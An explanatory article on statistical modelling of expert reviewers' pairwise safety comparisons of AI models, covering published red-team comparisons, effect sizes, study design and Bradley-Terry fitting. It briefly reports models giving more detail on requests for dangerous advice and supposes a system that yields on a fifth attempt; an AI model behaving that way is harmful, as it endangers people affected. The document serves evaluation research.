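# Modelling expert safety reviewers' pairwise comparisons of AI systems and testing their consistency

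## What a pairwise safety comparison is and how it has been used

A pairwise safety comparison is a person's judgement of which of two AI systems is safer, usually based on the systems' answers to the same prompt. AI developers have collected such judgements from security professionals and other specialists to find out whether a new model is safer than an older one. A single judgement carries little information, but a statistical model can use a few hundred of them to score and rank the systems. The ranking is useful only if the reviewers would mostly give the same judgements again. If the order of the answers on the screen swayed them, or if their standards changed from one week to the next, the ranking partly reflects how and when the comparisons were made.

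A reviewer is an expert who judges which of two AI systems is safer. A case is the prompt, transcript or scenario on which the reviewer compares them, and a judgement is one reviewer's answer to one comparison on one occasion.

### Why reviewers choose instead of giving marks

Asking reviewers to choose between two systems avoids much of the inconsistency that arises when they give each system a mark, say from 1 to 10. One reviewer's 7 may be another's 5, and the same reviewer may mark more harshly after an afternoon of reading alarming transcripts. But a harsh reviewer who would have given the two systems 4 and 3 makes the same choice as a lenient one who would have given them 9 and 8. Psychologists have used paired comparisons for about a century, partly for this reason.

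Pass rates against a written policy avoid the personal scale, but they stop distinguishing between models once nearly every response passes. OpenAI (2024) reported such a case in the system card for its o1 model, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests. On a standard set of requests for disallowed content, the older GPT-4o avoided unsafe output 99% of the time and o1 100%, which leaves almost nothing to compare. On a harder set the figures were 71.3% and 92%. Harder prompts therefore help for a while, but the developer has to keep rewriting the test as models improve, and each new version makes the scores no longer comparable with earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

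The main content-safety tables in recent cards still report rates of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives the share of outputs that do not break policy, and the Astra card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by the rate of "safe completions". A rate has a clear advantage over a comparison because it describes a single system, whereas "A is safer than B" can be true when both are dangerous. The number of pairs to compare also grows faster than the number of systems, from three pairs for three systems to 45 for ten.

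### What the data look like

The raw data are a list of judgements, each recorded with who made it, what they compared, when, and in which arrangement. The four rows below are invented examples.

| Reviewer | Case | Session | Shown first | Shown second | Judged safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 14 | March | A | B | A |
| Ana | 14 | March | B | A | A |
| Ana | 14 | June | A | B | B |
| Ben | 14 | March | A | B | B |

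In March Ana judged the same comparison twice, with the systems' positions swapped the second time, and chose system A both times. In June she judged it again and chose system B. Ben had chosen system B in March, disagreeing with Ana's choice that month.

Analysts usually add such rows up into counts. In an invented example with three systems, A, B and C, and 30 judgements for each pair, reviewers judged A safer than B in 20, B safer than C in 20, and A safer than C in 24. A looks safest and C least safe, although reviewers judged B safer than A in a third of their comparisons of the two.

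The standard way to make sense of such a split is to assume that each system has a score, a number nobody observes, with higher meaning judged safer. On any one occasion the reviewer's impression of a system is its score plus some random variation, and the reviewer picks the system that makes the better impression. In symbols, the reviewer picks A over B when

s_A + e_A > s_B + e_B,

where s stands for the score and e for the random part. The noise parameter sets how large the random part tends to be. Together the scores and the noise fix the choice probability, the chance that the reviewer picks a given system in a given comparison. Equal scores make it one half. A gap in scores that is large next to the noise pushes it towards certainty.

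The 20 out of 30 is a rough estimate of a choice probability. Even if the 30 judgements were independent, a 95% interval around it would run from roughly 49% to 81%. The count also doesn't show why the judgements split. One reviewer may have judged the same case 30 times and wavered. Thirty reviewers may have judged it once each, with ten of them holding a different idea of what safe means. Or one reviewer may have judged 30 different cases without wavering, because A behaved better on 20 of them and B on ten. A model that puts all of this variation into one noise parameter will fit the counts equally well in each situation.

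Separating these possibilities requires distinguishing repeatability, agreement and validity. Repeatability is how often one reviewer gives the same answer when the same comparison is repeated within a short time, as Ana did in March. Agreement is how often different reviewers give the same answer to the same comparison; Ana and Ben gave different answers. Validity is whether the judgement tracks actual safety. A reviewer who always picks the shorter answer will be almost perfectly repeatable, and a panel that shares the habit will agree almost perfectly, but neither result is evidence of which system is safer.

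Consistency covers repeatability, stability, the absence of a position effect, and transitivity. Stability means that a reviewer's underlying scores stay the same from one session to a later one (Ana's change of mind in June could be a failure of stability, or just noise). A position effect is a tendency to pick the system on the left, or the first one, regardless of which system it is. Transitivity means that a reviewer who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C.

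### Two comparisons by red teamers

OpenAI has published several such comparisons judged by red teamers, people a developer asks to probe a model for harmful behaviour. For the o1 system card of December 2024, members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network held open-ended conversations in an interface that showed answers from GPT-4o and o1 side by side without identifying the models. They could rate model A as less safe, model B as less safe, or both as equally safe, or they could answer "Unknown". GPT-4o served as a safety baseline, and the pairing also made it easier to find prompts on which o1 might do worse.

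The red teamers rated o1 safer in 59.75% of conversations and GPT-4o safer in 28.48%, with ties in 11.76%. These shares add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so OpenAI must have left out the "Unknown" answers or counted them in another category. It also included only conversations in which a red teamer perceived at least one answer as unsafe, so the results are weak evidence of how the models compare in ordinary use.

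OpenAI then examined the conversations in which red teamers judged o1 less safe than GPT-4o. Often o1 had given more detail in response to a request for dangerous advice, or had engaged more deeply with a risky plan while GPT-4o stayed generic. Some red teamers also preferred GPT-4o because its refusals explained more and pointed to resources, while o1's were terse. These are different reasons for calling a system safer, and whether preferring the fuller refusal reflects a judgment about safety depends on what the question was meant to measure.

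The comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) was narrower, covering only the planning of violent attacks. Twenty-five red teamers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security compared gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with OpenAI's earlier model o3, again without knowing which was which. They rated the answers throughout each conversation, and OpenAI normalized the ratings by conversation and by user, presumably so that one long conversation or one busy red teamer would not dominate the total. The red teamers judged gpt-5-thinking safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. That interval may be too narrow if the calculation treated all the judgements as independent, since they came from only 25 people. OpenAI attributed the result to how much detail the answers contained and to "safe-completions" training, which aims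 at the most helpful answer the safety policy allows instead of simply complying or refusing.

### The two effect sizes are probably on different scales

With both results OpenAI gave an effect size, Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂.

The transformation stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points matter more than they do in the middle. OpenAI reported h = 0.319 for o1 and h = 0.61 for gpt-5-thinking, and called the GPT-5 effect large. Taken at face value, the GPT-5 effect is almost twice as large as the o1 effect.

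It very likely isn't. The value of h depends on what is used as p₂, and the two natural choices are 50%, the share that two equally safe systems would each get, and the losing system's share. When the two systems' shares add up to 100%, the losing share is as far below 50% as the winning share is above it, so using the losing share gives exactly double the h that using 50% gives.

For GPT-5, comparing 65.1% with 34.9% gives the reported figure of 0.61, while comparing 65.1% with 50% gives 0.31. For o1, counting each tie as half a win raises 59.75% to 65.6%, and comparing that with 50% gives 0.318, very close to the reported 0.319. The other calculations are much further off. Comparing 59.75% with 28.48% gives 0.64, and dropping the ties before comparing with 50% gives 0.36. Judging from the published numbers, the o1 figure appears to use 50% as its reference and the GPT-5 figure appears to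 use the rival's share. The difference between 0.318 and 0.319 remains unexplained, since rounding in the shares is too small to account for it.

On the same scale, the effects are about 0.32 and 0.31. By Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Both effects therefore fall between small and medium, and even 0.61 would count as medium.

Similar effect sizes do not mean that safety improved by similar amounts. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o but GPT-5 with the much later o3, and the subjects also differed. The o1 figure comes only from conversations with at least one answer that looked unsafe. Excluding the rest probably removed many ties, which would move the result away from 50%, and OpenAI mentions no such filter for GPT-5. It is also unclear how OpenAI treated ties in the GPT-5 data. If it dropped them, the comparable o1 figure is 67.7%, with an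 h of 0.36, and the two results are slightly further apart.

### Comparisons of three or more systems

Neither of these designs could have tested transitivity, which requires at least three systems because a violation is a loop, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. OpenAI (2025) compared three systems in the system card for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. Red teamers saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and a near-final o3-mini in parallel, again without the models' names. The red teamer who conducted each conversation rated it, as did fellow red teamers and a data-labelling company.

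| Comparison | Own rating | Peers' rating | Labelling company's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini safer than GPT-4o | 73.3% | 83.1% | 82.4% |
| o3-mini safer than o1 | 51.9% | 50.4% | 49.9% |
| o1 safer than GPT-4o | 71.8% | 82.8% | 82.4% |

The bottom row shows why no single percentage should be given too much weight. It compares the same two models, at least by name, as the December 2024 comparison, where the share was 65.6% with ties counted as half. Here the share is 71.8% or about 82%, depending on who judged. The prompts had changed, and the models could now browse the web and run code. A choice probability therefore applies to a particular pair of systems, set of cases and set of reviewers. The peers' figures are close to the labelling company's, but that doesn't establish agreement, because two groups can both arrive at 82% while differing on many individual conversations.

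In all three rows the ranking is transitive, with o3-mini equal to o1 or slightly ahead, and both well ahead of GPT-4o. OpenAI computed the rows with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every system one score and derives all the choice probabilities from the scores. Under that model any two rows determine the third, so the table would look transitive even if the raw judgements contained loops. In the own-rating column, 73.3% corresponds to odds of 2.75 to 1 and 71.8% to odds of 2.55 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.08 to 1, or 51.9%, the published figure for o3-mini against o1.

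The comparisons may contain no loops because of how they were collected, which would not show that the reviewers were consistent. Red teamers always had the option "All the remaining generations are equally safe", and the word "remaining" suggests that they struck out the least safe answer and then judged the rest. OpenAI (2025) used a similar procedure for o3 and o4-mini in conversations with images. Red teamers repeatedly chose the least safe completion, and OpenAI turned their choices into scores using Elo, a rating method from chess. Striking out answers one at a time produces a ranking, and a ranking cannot contain a loop, whatever the reviewer would have said about each pair separately.

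OpenAI published no repeatability figures with any of these four comparisons, so a reader cannot tell how often a red teamer would have reversed a rating on seeing the same answers again. It also did not say how the interface assigned the models to positions, so a habit of favouring one side could have inflated or diluted the result. In a hypothetical case, the GPT-5 red teamers picked the left-hand answer regardless of its content in a tenth of their judgements. If gpt-5-thinking was always on the left, its share of the remaining judgements would be 61% instead of 65.1%. If the models alternated sides evenly, its share would be 67%.

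## Designing the comparisons so that consistency can be tested

Tests of consistency need data that an ordinary comparison study does not collect. An analyst cannot estimate repeatability unless reviewers see some comparisons twice, and cannot separate a position effect from a real preference if system A was always on the left. An analyst can detect a loop in a reviewer's preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) only if that reviewer judged all three pairs. The designer has to plan for these tests before the first judgement, because later analysis cannot replace the missing data.

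### The wording of the question

"Which is safer?", "Which do you prefer?" and "Which would you deploy?" ask for different judgements. A preference reflects everything the reviewer notices, including tone and layout. A deployment question ties the answer to a professional standard, which is why Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025), in *UI-Bench*, asked 194 designers, developers and other professionals which of two AI-built websites they would be more likely to deliver to a client. They worried that asking which site people liked more would measure personal taste. For safety, though, a deployment question also makes reviewers weigh usefulness, since a system that refuses everything may be the safer one and still be unfit to deploy.

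The best evidence on how much judgments of "better" and "safer" differ comes from medicine. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 blinded comparisons from MOOVE, an online platform on which clinicians evaluate AI answers to clinical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries judged answers from 13 language models. They picked the better of two answers and also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counted as a clinically meaningful failure.

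For 5,168 comparisons, the data include the same clinician's scores for both answers, so each choice can be checked against that clinician's own view of safety. In the table below, the first column of figures is as published, and the other two are calculated by subtraction.

| Criterion | Chosen answer scored lower | Both scored the same | Chosen answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 4.0% | 42.0% | 54.0% |
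| Accuracy | 2.1% | 36.9% | 61.0% |
| Uncertainty management | 4.0% | 41.3% | 54.7% |
| Clinical reasoning | 2.4% | 39.1% | 58.5% |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than Elhassan and colleagues' claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The two harmlessness scores differed in 58.0% of comparisons, and in those clinicians chose the more harmless answer about 93% of the time (54.0% of all comparisons). The problem is the other 42%, where the scores were equal and the choice must have been decided by something other than harmlessness, or by a difference too fine for a five-point scale. In 19.8% of comparisons, the chosen answer had no advantage on any of the safety criteria. The 93% may also be too high, since a clinician who has just decided that one answer is better may score it higher on every criterion.

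To see what else drove the choices, the researchers fitted three logistic regressions, each using one group of differences between the answers to predict the choice. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features don't improve prediction and approaches 1 as prediction becomes perfect. Harmlessness and accuracy gave 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness, which the paper calls surface features, gave 0.588. Refusal and escalation gave 0.0002, but refusals were rare in these data, so this figure does not show that clinicians are indifferent to them.

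The paper emphasizes that the surface features came out ahead, but the margin is small and the groups overlap heavily. All the features together reach only 0.731, far less than the sum of the groups' separate scores. It is also odd to call completeness a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can hurt the patient.

Elhassan and colleagues then built an adjusted ranking. They reversed every choice in which the clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, and refitted the Bradley-Terry model. Several models changed places, and more conservative ones tended to move up. The rule is blunt because it overrides a choice even if the chosen answer did better on the other criterion, and it does not address the much larger group of tied scores. At the rates in the table, it would reverse at most about 6% of choices. The original choices have to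 stay in the data for testing consistency, since no reviewer made the reversed ones.

The study's comparison across models is harder to interpret. It reports a Spearman rank correlation of −0.64 between preference rank and the rate of harmlessness failures. If the calculation used rank numbers, where 1 is the most preferred model, the negative sign means that preferred models failed more often. If it used preference scores, where higher is better, it means that they failed less often, which would undercut the paper's argument. Neither method gives −0.64 when applied to the published table. Using rank numbers for the 12 models listed there gives about +0.06, which is practically no relationship, and including the one missing model could not bring that anywhere near −0.64.

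The models also faced different tasks, as the paper acknowledges. Specialties chose the models relevant to their work, and models that can read images were given difficult image cases more often. These included electrocardiograms, on which 89.9% of answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy. A model's failure rate therefore depends partly on which cases it was given. The choice-by-choice results are more reliable, because each clinician scored two answers to the same case.

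MOOVE's clinicians never answered "Which is safer?", so the study cannot show that this wording would have closed the gap. It still gives developers a good reason to ask about safety directly when that is what they want to know.

Smaller changes of wording may matter too. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) tried 13 questions on crowdworkers who were comparing pairs of chatbot conversations. Among the four questions about how interesting the speakers were, agreement ranged from 69.6% for the question asking which speaker was more boring to 86.7% for the best positive wording. With only about 20 answers per question, that gap could be chance, but it is a reason to be careful with "less safe", the negative wording OpenAI used for o1. Li and colleagues also warn that high agreement does not guarantee that people understood the question as intended.

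A reasonable wording for a safety panel would be "Which answer leaves people at lower risk of serious harm, including people other than the user?" Whatever wording is used should stay the same in every session, because otherwise the effect of rewording the question will look like a change in the reviewers' judgement.

### The unit compared, and why transcripts should be frozen

Reviewers can compare single replies, whole transcripts or, loosely, whole systems. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) tested five ways of having crowdworkers judge chatbots on qualities such as how human they sounded, in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. No method was best in every case. Choosing between two replies at every turn worked well when one model's replies clearly fitted the conversation better, while comparing complete conversations worked better when the difference emerged only after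 several turns.

Many safety failures are of that slower kind. A system that refuses a dangerous request four times and gives in on the fifth looks safe in most of its individual replies. With the turn-by-turn method, the reviewer may also never see what a model does after its own bad reply, because both models continue from the reply the reviewer picks. Transcripts are therefore usually the better unit for safety. A verdict on a whole system is best based on many transcripts, because a reviewer who has just used the system for a week will judge it on whatever happened to come up.

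Free-form conversations cannot be repeated exactly. The reviewer's second message depends on the first reply, so a small early difference leads to a different conversation. Even identical messages can get different replies, because language models usually choose each word partly at random, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature. At temperature 0 they should always take the most probable word, but *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs for gpt-4o-mini and 9% for a small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

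*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces the variation at temperature 0 mainly to how busy the server is. The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes the model's choice of word. These differences compound over a long conversation, as *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points out.

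A frozen transcript is the saved text of a conversation, which every reviewer sees in exactly the same form each time. If a reviewer's judgement changes on a repeat, the cause must lie with the reviewer or with the arrangement on the screen. If the systems generated new responses for the repeat, a consistent reviewer might change their judgement because one system behaved worse the second time.

When transcripts are frozen, reviewers can no longer probe a weakness they suspect, and they may find it harder to judge a conversation they took no part in. It makes sense for red teamers to hold the conversations and for a panel to judge the saved transcripts afterwards. In OpenAI's o3-mini comparison, red teamers and a labelling company rated conversations that others had held, which suggests that this arrangement is practical. Each transcript is also only one sample of a system's behaviour. Reviewers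 can judge ten transcripts very consistently even if those transcripts represent the system badly, so the panel needs many cases, or several transcripts for each.

### Blinding

Reviewers should not know which system produced which transcript. Hiding the name won't be enough if the system introduces itself in its first line, so such traces have to be removed too. Jung and colleagues even cleaned up the web addresses of the sites their experts compared. Some systems will still be recognisable by their style. Asking reviewers at the end to guess which system produced each transcript shows how well the blinding worked.

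The interface should also hide other people's opinions from the reviewer. In *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), professional designers compared screen designs made by AI agents without seeing the automated scores or the agents' identities. When comparisons are repeated, the reviewer's own earlier answers should be hidden too, because a reviewer could copy them and appear perfectly consistent across repeats.

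### Whether to allow ties

People often declare ties when they are allowed to. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare chatbots. Roughly 30–40% of the votes were draws. The gap between two models' ratings hardly predicted whether they would draw, so a draw is weak evidence that the models are equally good. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest questions than on others, and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. A tie on safety is even more ambiguous, because both answers may be harmless or both may be dangerous.

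Forcing a choice, as Jung and colleagues did, makes reviewers guess when they are indifferent. These guesses lower repeatability and can produce loops by chance. They could be numerous if MOOVE is any guide, since clinicians gave 42% of pairs equal harmlessness scores. Allowing ties creates other problems. One reviewer may use the option freely and another almost never. Ties can also make a stable ranking harder to reach. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry models needed many more observations to do so when a large share of comparisons were draws.

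A compromise is to require reviewers to choose one system and then ask how big the difference was, with "none that matters" as an option. Every comparison then produces a choice to analyse, and the analyst can check whether a reviewer is inconsistent only on pairs that seemed equal. The next section covers choice models that handle ties directly.

### Why an absolute check is needed as well

A comparison can show that one system is safer than another, but not that either is safe. The score model from the previous section uses only the difference between two scores, so it predicts the same judgements for two safe systems as for two dangerous ones with the same gap. In MOOVE, the most preferred model, GPT-OSS-120B, also had the highest rate of harmlessness failures of the 12 models listed, at 18.0%.

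The simplest remedy is to ask about each transcript separately, for instance whether the answer would be acceptable from a released system, and to report the failure rate next to the ranking. It is better to ask in another session, or to ask other reviewers, so that the answers don't just repeat the choices made in the comparisons. Huang and colleagues separated the two tasks by having AI judges score the designs on 22 criteria while designers made the comparisons. The scores agreed with the designers' choices in 76.58% of comparisons, so neither could have replaced the other.

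Another option is for the developer to pick transcripts that its safety team considers only just acceptable and enter them in the comparisons as a reference, as if they came from one more system. A system that scores below the reference falls short of a known standard, even if it scores higher than every other real system.

### Which pairs to show and which to repeat

With three systems, reviewers can judge every pair, but with many more that becomes too much work. Jung and colleagues ranked ten tools from 4,075 judgements, using software to choose the pairs as the results came in. The software favoured pairs that were evenly matched or still uncertain, and penalised pairs that the expert had already seen. This makes sense for a quick ranking, but it is nearly the opposite of what is needed to test consistency, because it discourages repeats and makes the selection of pairs depend on earlier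 judgements.

The comparisons must at least link all the systems. If reviewers compare A only with B, and C only with D, no model can rank A against C. Comparing A with B and B with C links the three systems, but testing transitivity also requires comparing A with C. A study with too many systems to compare every pair should therefore include some sets of three in which every pair is compared. Every system should also answer every case, to avoid MOOVE's problem of unequal tasks.

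Including a few pairs in which both transcripts come from the same system also helps, because a clear preference for one side would point to a fault in the procedure. Li and colleagues ran three such checks, and all came out close to 50–50.

The designer should randomly choose which comparisons to repeat. Repeating only close ones would make reviewers look less consistent than they are, and repeating only obvious ones would make them look more consistent. Some repeats should keep the original left-right arrangement, so that a changed answer reflects the reviewer's own noise. Others should swap it, so that a changed answer can also reflect any position effect. The gap between showings should be long enough for reviewers to forget their answer but short enough that their standards don't shift. A day or two is probably a fair compromise for single replies, though a memorable transcript may need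 longer.

### A plan for three systems

Here is an invented plan for the running example, with systems A, B and C and 30 judgements per pair. Three reviewers each judge the same ten cases, with one frozen transcript from each system per case. Each reviewer judges all three pairs on every case, making 30 comparisons per reviewer and 90 in all. Any loop in a reviewer's judgements of a case will therefore be visible.

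| Pair | First judgements | First-named system on the left | Repeats, same arrangement | Repeats, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| B and C | 30 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| A and C | 30 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

Each reviewer sees each system in a pair on the left half the time, and repeats a fifth of the comparisons, two for each pair of systems. The first session has 18 new comparisons. The second, two days later, has the remaining 12 mixed with six repeats from the first session, so that the repeats don't stand out. The order is random and different for each reviewer, except that comparisons on the same case are never consecutive. At ten minutes per comparison, each reviewer spends six hours. Six repeats give little information about any one reviewer's consistency, and "Estimating consistency from repeated judgements" covers how many are needed.

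### How many judgements one pair needs

The 30 judgements per pair in this plan are enough to show how the method works, but too few to detect a modest difference in safety. Suppose the true choice probability is 60%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of telling it apart from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of independent judgements needed is about

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194.

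The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The square roots are the standard deviations of a single judgement when the choice probability is 50% and 60%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) has a slightly simpler formula that uses the 50% standard deviation for both and gives 196 judgements.

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. Telling a choice probability of 55% from 50% takes about 783 judgements. If A beats B two times in three, detecting it reliably takes about 69. Thirty are enough only if the choice probability is around 75% or more.

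Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements and putting its result into the formula. A pilot of this size is very imprecise. In Lee's own example, 50 judgements give a choice probability of 56%, which implies that 90% power requires 731 judgements. But a 95% interval around that 56% runs from about 42% to 70%, so the true requirement could be under 100 or far beyond any budget. It is safer to decide in advance what size of difference would matter and plan for that.

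The figure of 194 is also only correct if every judgement is decisive and independent. If reviewers may declare ties and 30–40% of their judgements are ties, as on Chatbot Arena, the study needs about 277 to 324 judgements to get 194 decisive ones. Repeats don't count towards the total, because a second judgement of the same transcripts by the same person adds little new information about the systems. Different judgements by one reviewer also tend to resemble each other. If each reviewer makes m judgements and any two judgements by the same reviewer have correlation ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per reviewer and an invented correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the study needs about 369 judgements instead of 194, and 37 reviewers instead of 20.

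## Choosing and fitting a choice model with noise

A choice model turns the counts from reviewers' pairwise judgements into one score per system, using an assumption about the noise in those judgements. The assumption matters because careful reviewers comparing similar systems can produce the same counts as careless reviewers comparing very different ones.

### From impressions to choice probabilities

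In the score model introduced earlier, a reviewer picks A over B when s_A + e_A > s_B + e_B, or equivalently when e_B − e_A < s_A − s_B. The choice probability is therefore the chance that the random difference on the left falls below the gap in scores on the right. If the random difference has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, this gives

P(A over B) = F((s_A − s_B)/σ),

where σ is the noise parameter and F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise, which gives the chance that a random difference measured in units of σ falls below a given value. The standard models differ only in the shape of F.

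The oldest model uses the normal distribution. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the observation that the same person judges the same pair differently on different occasions. He concluded that the impression an object makes must fluctuate, and he applied the idea to handwriting samples and children's drawings as well as to weights. His full formula lets each object have its own amount of fluctuation:

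P(A over B) = Φ((s_A − s_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)).

Φ is the form F takes when the fluctuations are normally distributed, and r is the correlation between the two fluctuations. A reviewer in a generous mood sees both systems as safer than usual, which makes r positive. The shared part of the fluctuations cancels out of the comparison. If a good answer makes the one beside it look worse, r is negative.

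Analysts mostly use Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, which sets r to zero and gives every object the same fluctuation. Three systems yield only three pairwise proportions, too few to estimate separate fluctuations. Even with r at zero and one system fixing the zero point and the unit, two scores and two fluctuations would remain unknown. Equal fluctuation is a doubtful assumption if one system behaves much more erratically than the others, but relaxing it requires at least four systems.

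The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With σ set to 1 and each system's strength defined as π = e^s, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a system with strength 4 beats a system with strength 1 in four comparisons out of five. Ernst Zermelo first used the model for chess in 1928, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

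### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning noise. His choice axiom holds that the odds between two options don't depend on which other options are available. Suppose reviewers asked to pick the safest of A, B and C choose them 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 of the time. If we remove C, the odds between A and B stay at 4 to 2 under the axiom, so they choose A two thirds of the time.

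Luce's choice axiom and the logistic version of Thurstone's model make identical predictions for pairs (Yellott, 1977, *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*). Several distributions of the individual impressions produce logistic differences, and pairwise data cannot distinguish between them. Choices among three options single out one of them, the double exponential (Gumbel) distribution.

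An analyst of pairwise judgements can ignore this, but it matters when reviewers see several answers at once. In OpenAI's comparison of o3 and o4-mini, red teamers repeatedly chose the least safe answer. If answers A, B and C have strengths of 4, 2 and 1, a reviewer who follows the axiom when picking the safest answer picks A 57% of the time. If the reviewer instead follows the axiom when removing the least safe answer one at a time, with the same pairwise probabilities, A is the last one left 61% of the time. Scores from the two procedures are therefore not quite interchangeable.

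### Fitting the running example

In the invented running example, reviewers preferred A to B by 20 to 10, B to C by 20 to 10 and A to C by 24 to 6, so the odds were 2 to 1, 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply along a chain, and 2 × 2 = 4, so strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C reproduce all three results exactly. Real counts almost never fit exactly, so the analyst has to look for the strengths that fit best.

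The usual criterion is the likelihood, the probability of the observed judgements given a set of strengths. Analysts maximise its logarithm:

ℓ = 20 log P(A over B) + 10 log P(B over A) + 20 log P(B over C) + 10 log P(C over B) + 24 log P(A over C) + 6 log P(C over A).

At the maximum, the model's expected number of wins for each system equals the number it actually won: 44 for A, 30 for B and 16 for C. A simple procedure finds the strengths. It starts with every strength at 1 and then updates each one repeatedly, in A's case by

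new π_A = 44 / (30/(π_A + π_B) + 30/(π_A + π_C)).

In the first round, A gets 44/(15 + 15) = 1.47, B gets 1 and C gets 0.53. Only the ratios matter, so the table shows each round's strengths rescaled to make C's equal to 1.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 1.88 | 1 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.04 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.76 | 2.03 | 1 |
| Final | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths: 1.386 for A, 0.693 for B and 0 for C. On the Elo scale, which multiplies the base-10 logarithm of the strength by 400, A is about 241 points above C. The log-likelihood is −53.2, compared with −62.4 if all three systems were equally safe. Twice the difference is 18.4. If the systems were equally safe and the judgements were independent, a value at least that large would arise by chance in about one in 10,000 studies.

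Standard errors come from how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. A pair judged n times with choice probability p contributes n × p × (1 − p) units of information about the gap between its two systems, which is 6.67 for A and B, 6.67 for B and C, and 4.8 for A and C. A lopsided pair contributes less because its result is easier to predict. With C fixed at zero, these contributions form the information matrix for the scores of A and B:

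| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.67 + 4.8 = 11.47 | −6.67 |
| B | −6.67 | 6.67 + 6.67 = 13.33 |

Inverting this matrix gives variances of 0.123 for A's score and 0.106 for B's. Their square roots, 0.351 and 0.325, are the standard errors.

The standard error of the gap between A and B is 0.325. Combining their two standard errors as if they were independent gives 0.48, which is too large because both scores are measured from C and so share C's uncertainty. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, recommends publishing quasi-standard errors, which are adjusted so that readers can combine any two of them as if they were independent. Here they are 0.248 for A, 0.210 for B and 0.248 for C.

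The gap of 0.693 between A and B then has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 1.33, which corresponds to a choice probability between 51% and 79%. The count of 20 out of 30 alone gave roughly 49% to 81%. The model's interval is a little narrower because, if the model is right, the comparisons with C also provide information about A and B. Both intervals assume independent judgements.

The procedure fails if one system wins every comparison. If A had won all 60 of its comparisons, a higher score for A would always fit better, so the estimate would grow without limit. Hamilton and colleagues give the general condition for avoiding this, which is that however one divides the systems into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. A small study with one clearly dangerous system can easily fail to meet this condition. Cattelan mentions two remedies that keep the estimates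 finite, a penalty on extreme scores and a correction for bias.

### Checking the fit

The scores alone don't show whether the model fits. Bradley-Terry scores depend only on how many comparisons each system won in total, not on which opponents it beat. Suppose reviewers had split 15–15 both on A versus B and on B versus C, but had preferred A to C by 29 to 1. The totals would again be 44, 30 and 16, so the scores would be the same: 1.386, 0.693 and 0.

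Those scores predict 20, 20 and 24 wins, while the invented reviewers produced 15, 15 and 29. A chi-squared test, which divides each squared difference by the predicted count and adds up the results, gives 12.7 on one degree of freedom. If the model were correct, a misfit at least that large would have a probability below one in a thousand. A ranking should therefore come with a table of observed and predicted counts. The section "Testing transitivity" discusses what such a misfit implies about the reviewers.

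### Normal or logistic noise

The choice between the normal and logistic curves rarely affects the ranking. Under the normal model, a choice probability of two thirds corresponds to a gap of 0.431. Two such gaps add up to 0.861, which predicts that A beats C in 80.5% of comparisons. The logistic model predicts 80%, which matches the rate in the reviewers' comparisons. Refitting the normal model to all three pairs gives 66.4%, 66.4% and 80.2%.

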